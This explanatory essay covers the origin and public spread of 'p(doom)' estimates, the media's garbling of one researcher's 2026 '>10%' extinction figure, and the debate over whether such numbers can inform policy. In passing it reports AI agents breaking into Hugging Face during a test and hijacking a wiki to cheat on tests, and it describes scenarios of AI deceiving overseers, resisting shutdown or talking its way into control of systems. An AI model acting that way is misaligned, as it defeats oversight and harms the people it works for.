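# How informal probabilities of AI catastrophe affect public perception and the credibility of AI safety

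## What p(doom) means and how it reached the public

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) means the probability of an event A. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 10%" often doesn't specify which catastrophe they mean or by when it would happen.

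The expression comes from the small community of researchers, forecasters and writers who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described several of their fears for general readers: people might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, an AI system might deceive its overseers and resist shutdown, or AI might improve itself faster than anyone can follow. People in the field often call the worst outcomes existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term would also cover a future in which people survive but have lost all say over what happens to them.

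People disagree about whether publicly giving a probability for such an event helps or hurts, partly because they mean different things by "probability" and by "credibility".

### A weather forecast and a hunch about a marriage

When a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, she is predicting a definite event: measurable rain at a certain place between certain hours. By tomorrow night everyone will know whether it happened. Anyone can check her past forecasts by seeing whether rain fell on about three in ten of the days for which she said 30%. She also has records of many past days with conditions similar to tomorrow's. Those days are her reference class, the set of past cases from which she estimates how likely a new event is.

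Suppose she then says over dinner that a friend's marriage has a 30% chance of failing. The sentence has the same form, and she may know the couple better than any statistician could. But she has not said whether failure means divorce, separation or twenty unhappy years, or by when it would have to happen, and nobody will check her forecast against the outcome. Her 30% is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes that something will happen, as opposed to a frequency counted from past cases.

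Subjective probabilities are legitimate, and people change jobs and turn down surgery because of them. The friend could also improve her estimate of the couple's chance of divorce. She could define the event as divorce within ten years, look up the divorce rate among couples of a similar age, and adjust it for what she knows about this couple.

Every p(doom) is a subjective probability, and the hardest step in estimating it is finding a base rate, because no one has records of earlier civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. Forecasters can only argue from loosely similar cases, such as the fate of the Neanderthals after modern humans arrived, and different forecasters will choose different cases. They can still specify the event and the deadline, but people who give numbers vary widely in whether they do.

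An informal estimate is a probability that someone gives in conversation, an interview or a post, without a stated method or a precise definition of the event. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect elicited forecasts, which have a defined event, a deadline and a recorded procedure. For example, a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. Because the respondents were answering the same question, others could compare their answers and see how much they differed, though the answers were still beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

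In a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher sketched a way of estimating p(doom) that borrows from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers break a possible accident into component failures and estimate the probability of each. The researcher would start from a particular decision, ask at what probability the choice would change, and then divide the problem into sub-questions for different experts. If a government would act on any probability above 1%, for example, disagreement over whether the risk is 10% or 40% would not affect that decision. The researcher admitted to not yet having worked out how to do all of this properly, but the approach is much more structured than offering a number when an interviewer asks for one.

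### From a forum comment to the news

The earliest use of p(doom) traced so far seems to be a comment posted on 25 May 2009 by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and in the risks of AI. Tyler was writing sceptically about predictions of the end of the world in general. He wondered why p(doom) "has apparently been so consistently overestimated" and suggested attention-seeking as one reason, adding that "doom sells". His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century* and found that people paid attention.

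In 2010 Tyler, the first person known to have used the term, used it to accuse the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence of profiting from its warnings of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI at this non-profit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tyler wrote that anyone interested in "DOOM, or p(DOOM)" might do better than to consult a group that "wants your dollars to help them SAVE THE WORLD". Other readers voted the comment down.

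The next use on record, eleven years later, is quite different in tone. It appears in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), the log of a written conversation of 6 November 2021. Yudkowsky was describing how an AI system might learn to manipulate people and go on to kill everyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he could see how this led to catastrophe if the programmers ignored the early warning sign. He wrote that whether they would ignore it was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that an estimate of the overall risk might depend on it. Shah did not explain the term, and Yudkowsky answered the point about the programmers without asking what it meant.

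That exchange suggests that both men already knew the expression, although it would also have been easy to understand without having seen it before. How it got from Tyler to Shah is unknown. Researchers may have used it among themselves for years without leaving a public trace. Someone may equally have coined it again, which would have been easy in a community that wrote P(A) for all sorts of things and talked about doom every day. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, cautiously reported that Yudkowsky popularised the term after 2009. The 2021 log offers little support for this, since it was Shah who used the expression there. Yudkowsky's side has also turned against the habit of quoting these numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares against building superintelligence, criticises people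 in Silicon Valley for trading them "a bit like baseball cards".

The wider public met the idea in 2023. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which convinced many people that AI was advancing quickly, and within months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, were warning of disaster. In May Fortune (2023) covered a former OpenAI safety researcher's warning that AI could destroy humanity. The article also cited a Stanford survey in which 36% of researchers said that handing important decisions to advanced AI could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe". That 36% is the share of respondents who agreed that a catastrophe could happen, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the probability of one. In the same month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and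 nuclear war but included no number.

The shorthand spread anyway. The New York Times wrote about it before the end of the year, and in 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records. By June 2025 the trade publication eWeek was explaining a phrase "once considered a dark joke", while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and Axios reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers calculate such odds. Axios explained that inside a laboratory a figure of 10% can reflect enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside tended to hear it as a safety alarm.

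### How people give the numbers

One person can have two estimates, as Hinton does. In 2024 he said "I actually think the risk" of the existential threat "is more than 50 percent", ateaching quoted on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Axios gives his estimate as 10% to 20%. The higher figure is his own impression, and the lower one is his estimate after allowing for the opinions of colleagues who think the danger is smaller. Advocates of a halt have quoted the higher figure, and news reports more often quote the lower one. A reader who sees only one of them has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

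Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his best-known answer on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said "I really hate that term" before answering, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, and he didn't specify a time frame. Axios told its readers that the question was about AI destroying humanity. TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, interpreted the answer as also covering badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems", which is a much wider range of outcomes.

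Elon Musk's number is best known in paraphrase. Axios wrote that he had put the risk "as high as 20%", and eWeek wrote that he said in 2024 that there was a 20% chance. It is unclear from these reports whether 20% was his upper limit or his best guess.

Other people have been more careful, at least in part. In 2023 the researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. Either figure could be called his p(doom), though the second is more than double the first. The same year an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. The question was precise, but she made clear that her answer had no method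 behind it, saying "off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was even more open in 2011, when he said of the probability of extinction within about a year of human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

People who repeat a number tend to leave out details like Legg's second sentence. The eWeek article, for example, gives a figure each for Amodei and Musk but no deadline for either.

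### Four things that lost credibility could mean

Credibility, strictly defined, is how competent and honest an audience believes a speaker to be. People who argue about p(doom) use the word more loosely, and the claim that the numbers "hurt credibility" can refer to any of four effects.

| Effect on the listener | What the listener might think | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieves the risk | "AI is not going to kill everyone." | Ask for the listener's own estimate of the danger |
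| Thinks the speaker incompetent | "He made that number up." | Ask for ratings of the speaker's expertise |
| Thinks the speaker dishonest | "She is trying to sell me something." | Ask for ratings of honesty, and about motives |
| Declines to act | "Perhaps so, but I have other things to worry about." | Record support for a law, donations or votes |

The same statement can lead people to doubt a speaker's competence or his honesty. Axios reported that much of the public saw the September 2026 statement either as a communications blunder or as deliberate "fear marketing" by a company about to sell shares. People who call it a blunder think the researcher spoke clumsily but may well find him sincere, while those who call it marketing think he knew exactly what he was doing. Neither reading implies any view about how dangerous AI is, since a person could dismiss the statement as a sales pitch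 and still be quite frightened of AI.

Criticism of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off that episode, was also about the speaker. Fortune (2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without "actual proof and receipts", and the AI correspondent Ian Krietzberg, who objected that Coxon had revealed only public information about the companies. Neither objection implies that AI is safe. Both would apply even if nobody had mentioned a percentage, so not every loss of credibility around a p(doom) figure is caused by the figure.

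A person's estimate of the risk also does not reliably predict how they act, even among people who build AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but remains optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows, Axios reported. Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Axios. A member of the public can accept a high figure and do nothing for similar reasons, or because there is nothing obvious to do. A voter who puts the risk at 1% may still favour strict regulation because they trust no one at the AI companies.

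L'Express attributed the estimate of 10% within ten years to Coxon, but his former colleague Evan Hubinger had given it. If a publication can confuse the two, its readers are unlikely to judge each researcher's credibility separately, and doubts about one may become doubts about the field.

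## One researcher's "more than 10%" in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He did not say how likely he thought this was.

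Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that evening. His team studies how future AI systems could misbehave and tests safeguards. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to.

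Hubinger then clarified that "the risk from present models is low", in a post that HuffPost Greece embeds in the original English. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

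Much of the later confusion comes from Hubinger's wording. He used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I" for the estimate. The "it" in the second sentence presumably means AI killing all humans, so the 10% is the chance that this happens, not the chance that it is possible. ">10%" also sets a minimum but no maximum, so someone whose estimate was 11% or 60% could have written it. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's ends around 2030.

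### Tuesday in California, Wednesday in Europe

News reports give different dates for these posts. Nolan (2026) dated Coxon's to Monday (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). CBS News reported that Coxon resigned on Tuesday and Hubinger replied on Wednesday (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Tom's Hardware reported that Coxon posted on Wednesday (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

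Time zones explain most of this. The address of every post on X includes a number that encodes the time of posting. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) links to Hubinger's reply, and the number in that link gives a posting time of 01:27 UTC on 9 September. That was 18:27 on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco and 02:27 on Wednesday in London, where CBS filed its story. The journalist Yashar Ali (2026) was describing both posts by 04:24 UTC, still Tuesday evening in California. Both statements therefore date from 8 September in California and 9 September in Europe, and a Monday date is wrong in any time zone.

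### What the press did to the number

Some versions moved the deadline, perhaps because Hubinger and Coxon had given different ones. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, gave Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly in the article but wrote "this decade" in the summary at the top. In her newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk quoted the post accurately but a few lines later restated it as a chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, moving the deadline for a 10% chance from ten years away to the end of 2030 raises the yearly risk from about 1% to about 2.4%. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, made the opposite mistake and extended Coxon's deadline to ten years.

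Outlets also differed on whose estimate it was. CBS presented it as Hubinger's own belief, and The Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, said that Anthropic had not officially assigned any such probability. The Los Angeles Times summary credited it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". The host, Geoff Bennett, later referred to what "he says" about a "roughly 10 percent chance", apparently meaning Coxon. L'Express attributed the estimate to Coxon and changed "more than 10%" to 10%. The Information, in *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, wrote that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger's "we" made it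 easy to read the estimate as the company's, but he had attached the decade only to his own estimate.

Most outlets reported a chance that AI "could kill" all humans, combining the verb from Hubinger's first sentence with the number from his second. Taken literally, that means a 10% chance that extinction is possible, which is a weaker claim than he seems to have meant. Shendruk's "will" is closer on this point, though her deadline is wrong. The otherwise careful Financial Express put the combined version in quotation marks, as if Hubinger had written it. The headline of *Anthropic-chefen*, on the Swedish site Dagens PS, translates as "The Anthropic boss: ten per cent risk that AI wipes out humanity". It avoids "could" but also leaves out "more than" and the deadline.

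Only some outlets reported that Hubinger considered present models low-risk. The Financial Express and Dagens PS included it, as did the websites of two radio stations, Gaydio and Manx Radio, in nearly identical reports. CBS, Tom's Hardware and the Los Angeles Times left it out. The Polish station RMF24, in *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość*, quoted the part of Hubinger's follow-up about superintelligence arriving faster than expected but omitted the reassurance about present models. Some early reports may have gone out before the follow-up appeared. Bennett offered reassurance without citing the follow-up, by asking Ramkumar to confirm that nobody was describing a chatbot "out to kill everybody".

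Some journalists tried to give readers a sense of scale. Tom's Hardware ran the subtitle "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", a joke about a New York football team. The subtitle conveys roughly how big 10% is, but "more than 10%" sets only a lower bound, so we can't tell whether Hubinger's figure is slightly less than the Jets' odds. Playoff odds also have a reference class, which Hubinger's figure lacks. Nolan compared his figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. She called the second figure close to Hubinger's but gave no deadline for it, so readers could not tell whether the two covered the same period.

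| Version | Whose estimate | Deadline | Event | Follow-up given with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | His own | Within the next decade | "It", after "could kill all humans" | Posted separately |
| CBS News | His own | Within the next decade | AI "could kill all humans" | No |
| The Financial Express | His own, not Anthropic's | Within the next decade | AI could kill all humans | Yes |
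| Tom's Hardware | His own | Within the next decade | AI could kill all humans | No |
| Los Angeles Times, article | His own | Within the next decade | Human extinction from AI | No |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Several researchers' | This decade | AI could wipe out humanity | No |
| Dagens PS, headline | "The Anthropic boss" | None | AI wipes out humanity | Only in the article |
| PBS News Hour, guest | "We" | Within a decade | The human race is extinct | No |
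| Shendruk, restatement | His own | By 2030 | AI will destroy us | No |
| L'Express | Coxon's | Within ten years | AI kills all humans | No |

An earlier deadline or a corporate "we" makes the claim more alarming, while "could" or a flat 10% instead of "more than 10%" makes it milder. Every version kept the number 10, but writers changed the words that specify what it means.

### Why this warning travelled

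Coxon's thread, which contained no probability, got far more views than Hubinger's reply. PBS reported more than 70 million views for the thread on the evening of 9 September, and a day later Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Hubinger's reply had passed 10 million, according to a BBC figure repeated in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

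Some of the coverage also gave no probability. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, mentions neither Hubinger nor his figure. When Bennett asked why this warning had drawn so much attention, Ramkumar cited Coxon's departure from the industry, the severity of his claims and the recent hacking incidents. According to Axios, the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. But his job also gave his backing authority, and he admitted that Anthropic had no plan, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the number in particular.

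The resignation cannot be the whole explanation, since other researchers had left with similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. (Fortune notes that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for that article and that an editor checked it.) Coxon did give up more than most. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which helped him answer the charge that his warning was marketing. But his thread already had over 115 million views by the time Axios published this.

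Seniority does not explain much either. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely and gave his own odds of catastrophe. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an Oxford audience that there were plausible scenarios in which AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", NDTV reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Both men were more senior than Coxon and Hubinger. The new element may have been that a current employee with direct responsibility for the problem said his company had not solved it. Dagens PS argued that this made the figure hard to dismiss as marketing, but Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

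The July breach of Hugging Face is a more plausible explanation. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the company, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models. Forlini thought the breach gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue, and both Coxon and his colleague Samuel Marks cited such incidents in making their case. The timing also fits, because Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Clark all spoke before the breach. But a letter from later in July suggests that the breach wasn't enough on its own. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed the letter, which asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Lichtenberg lists it among the earlier warnings that failed to produce a comparable political response.

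Lichtenberg emphasises anger about data centres. Polling showed opposition to them becoming a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey rejected the idea that building them rapidly was a good thing. Many Americans therefore already resented the industry when Coxon posted, but the polling doesn't show that resentment made them share his post.

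The only evidence about the effect of tone is the reactions of a few writers. Some found Hubinger's exclamation mark and cheerful agreement grotesque. The computer scientist Cal Newport called the rhetoric "brazen" in one of several critical essays prompted by the episode, and Tom's Hardware wrote that Hubinger "casually admitted" the danger. But Coxon's thread was solemn throughout and spread much further, so a jarring tone can explain at most the attention paid to Hubinger's reply.

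It may also have been partly luck. Lichtenberg uses the term "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's name for a belief that starts to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start with something as arbitrary as which accounts reposted a message first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

The changed climate after the July incidents is the best supported of these explanations, because similar warnings from equally or more prominent people spread much less before then. But this conclusion is an inference from about half a dozen cases that differ in many other ways.

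### The other news of those weeks

September 2026 is a poor test of what happens when the public hears a p(doom), because too much else was going on. Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, reported that fears of catastrophe entered public consciousness in the two months that began with OpenAI's disclosure of the breach in late July. By that account, the shift was under way well before Hubinger gave his number.

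His post appeared amid other AI news. OpenAI had released its Astra model the week before, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of artificial general intelligence. On Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. That weekend Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*. On Tuesday 8 September OpenAI told reporters that it was training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Anthropic disclosed its fourth security incident the same week, and on Saturday 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Electricity bills and job losses had already made AI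 a central issue in the November midterm elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Someone who became more afraid of AI that week, or more suspicious of the people warning about it, could have been reacting to any of this. Polls taken in the following weeks measured the combined effect.

Even someone who read only Hubinger's reply would have seen him give a number, endorse a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives, and say that the employer had no plan. To isolate the number's effect, an experimenter would have to show one group the full reply and a similar group the reply without its second sentence.

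The political effect of Hubinger's comments is also hard to isolate. On 9 September Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited them in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI, which is about as direct an effect as there is on record. But the Financial Times reported the same day that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, and that alone might well have led a British politician to write a similar letter.

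## The view that the numbers carry authority they have not earned

Some critics worry that people will trust informal probabilities of AI catastrophe too much because the numbers look like the percentages they get from weather forecasters and insurers. A politician who cites an estimate like Hubinger's in support of a treaty can't check it, and neither can the voters who would live under the treaty.

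The Princeton academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They ask readers to imagine that the two of them had predicted an 80% probability of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, and they think people in the AI debate have stopped asking. They object only to using such estimates in public policy, not to researchers estimating the risk as an academic exercise or companies using the estimates in their own decisions.

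### Past cases, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count past cases, calculate from a model of how the world works, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They argue that none of these methods works for AI extinction.

To set a premium, a car insurer looks up past accidents among drivers in the same city and narrows the group by age or type of car. Another analyst might choose a different group and get an answer that differs by perhaps 20%, which is close enough for this purpose.

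People have proposed reference classes for human extinction from AI, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. A reader commenting at AI as Normal Technology suggested meetings between unequal societies, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. But that comparison only helps once AI is smarter than people and separate from them, and the reader admitted that someone would still have to predict both.

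Even plentiful data may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extended the pattern to the whole human population. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The pattern holds over a range of death tolls spanning a factor of about 1,000, and the calculation assumes that it continues over a further factor of 10 million. If the line on a graph of the pattern bends down slightly, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000 or more.

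Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, accepting estimates of the probability of an impact large enough to threaten humanity although nobody has observed one. A sceptic can check each step behind these estimates. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. They can also use nuclear weapons tests and physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and destroy agriculture worldwide.

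An asteroid estimate of this kind leaves out what people would do about the asteroid, and titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether we would manage to deflect it. A forecaster can still calculate the risk from an asteroid if people do nothing. Another reader at AI as Normal Technology noted that this doesn't work for AI, because AI doesn't exist unless people build it, and the companies building it also try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Every p(doom) therefore depends on assumptions about what companies and governments will do, and people rarely state those assumptions when they give a number. A government deciding whether to intervene needs to know the risk with and without the intervention, and an estimate of "more than 10%" doesn't provide either figure.

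People have also tried to model AI risk. Several models assume that human-level AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, and then estimate that number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much shakier than the ones behind the asteroid estimate. Such models also don't cover whether people would lose control of the system.

A simpler kind of model multiplies the probabilities of separate steps. One of the essay's readers did this in the comments:

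| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| People build human-level AI | 95% |
| They build powerful agents before aligning them becomes trivially easy | 65% |
| Alignment fails for some of those agents | 20% |
| The misaligned agents are able to take over | 50% |
| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |

The product is about 1%. If the reader had put the failure of alignment at 60% and the absence of a well-behaved AI at 50%, the product would have been about 9%, and the method gives no guidance on which figures to use. Multiplication can also mislead when the steps are correlated. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. According to titotal, Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives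 the early ones is probably strong enough to survive the later ones.

### Trusting the forecaster instead

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and here Narayanan and Kapoor looked at estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts), according to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. The participants' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by factors of 100 or more, even after they had spent months trying to persuade one another.

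Narayanan and Kapoor found the written explanations more informative than the spread of estimates. When participants discussed how badly things might go once powerful AI existed, they relied on imagined scenarios rather than quantitative models. Some imagined an AI that talked its way into control of critical systems. Others imagined one that accidentally killed everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or one that went into space for resources and left Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

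Hunches can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey by the same institute, which titotal quotes, the median answer among 912 college graduates was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. Researchers who have thought about AI for years may have steadier views, but the result suggests that an ordinary person who hears "10%" has no firm estimate of their own to compare it with.

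Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's success on other questions, such as elections, does not show skill at predicting extinction. They add that a track record is poor evidence of whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events, and they support this by comparing two hypothetical forecasters. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of questions, and G scores slightly worse on those. If G's minimum is ε, the gap between their average scores shrinks with ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and with ε³ under the Brier rule, two standard ways of grading forecasts. The number of forecasts needed to tell F from G therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With a minimum of 1%, that is on the order of a hundred million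 forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

An examiner could detect such exaggeration empirically, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could. Their calculation compares total scores, in which ordinary events outweigh rare ones, but an examiner could look at the rare events alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%, so the examiner would have good reason to suspect her of exaggerating. The stronger objection is that even if she passed this test, we would have little reason to think her skill carried over to superintelligence.

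### Events that happen only once

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some probabilities for events that can't be repeated. They say they "largely agree" with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defended such probabilities earlier in 2024 in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They object to using the probability of AI catastrophe in policy, though they allow that somebody might one day find a better basis for it.

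Alexander argues that a probability is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If you suspect that a coin is biased but don't know which way, you should also say 50%, though you know much less about it. A listener who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number has to ask. He also cites Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, and writes that events its members call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, even when each event is unique.

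Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman recalls that in December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

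This is good evidence that people can forecast one-off events. But it is easier to forecast whether an army massing at a border will cross it within the year than to forecast an AI catastrophe. Russia had invaded its neighbours before, and the forecasters could follow the build-up day by day. Hickman's comparison with nuclear war is closer to the AI case. She cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who thinks predicting nuclear use today is about as hard as predicting that year's US election using only results from before 1804. Acton still recommends trying, because forecasters have to ask which events would raise or lower the odds. That gives policymakers more reason to do the exercise than to rely on the resulting number, and Hickman herself says the details of the p(doom) distribution matter less than spotting the precursors of a catastrophe.

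Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than most. He says that if you knew nothing, you should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also started from complete ignorance but got a "very high" chance of doom, because most possible arrangements of atoms contain no humans. No particular number follows from ignorance alone, since the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Alexander avoids this problem by arguing that nobody is completely ignorant. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. This narrows the range a little, but someone at 0.1% and someone at 30% could both agree with it.

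He also compares "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" with "climatologists believe global warming is real", and says that each statement points to arguments the listener can read. This is a fair defence of quoting Bengio. Climatologists, however, can show how they get from temperature records to a warming rate. Bengio's writings may give good reasons for worry, but a reader can accept all of them without arriving at 20% rather than 5%. The number reflects how worried he is, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it adds no evidence of its own.

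### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor write that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anybody an explanation, because people can take the bet or leave it. But they hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials restrict the open release of AI models, for example, they must be able to justify this to people who would have benefited from those models. If the restriction depends on a probability, officials must be able to explain the probability, and they can get that explanation only from the forecaster.

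Small differences between these probabilities matter a great deal. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. An official who weighs costs against benefits in this way could justify stopping AI development at 1% but might struggle to at 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most people would consider both probabilities "pretty low".

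The principle seems sound, but it requires a government to give reasons, and a probability is only one kind of reason. Officials could defend compulsory security tests by pointing to the break-in at Hugging Face without mentioning extinction. One reader replied that if a spaceship full of giant aliens landed tomorrow, people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until somebody understood them better, even though nobody could calculate a p(doom). So the case for restricting AI doesn't depend on having a reliable probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

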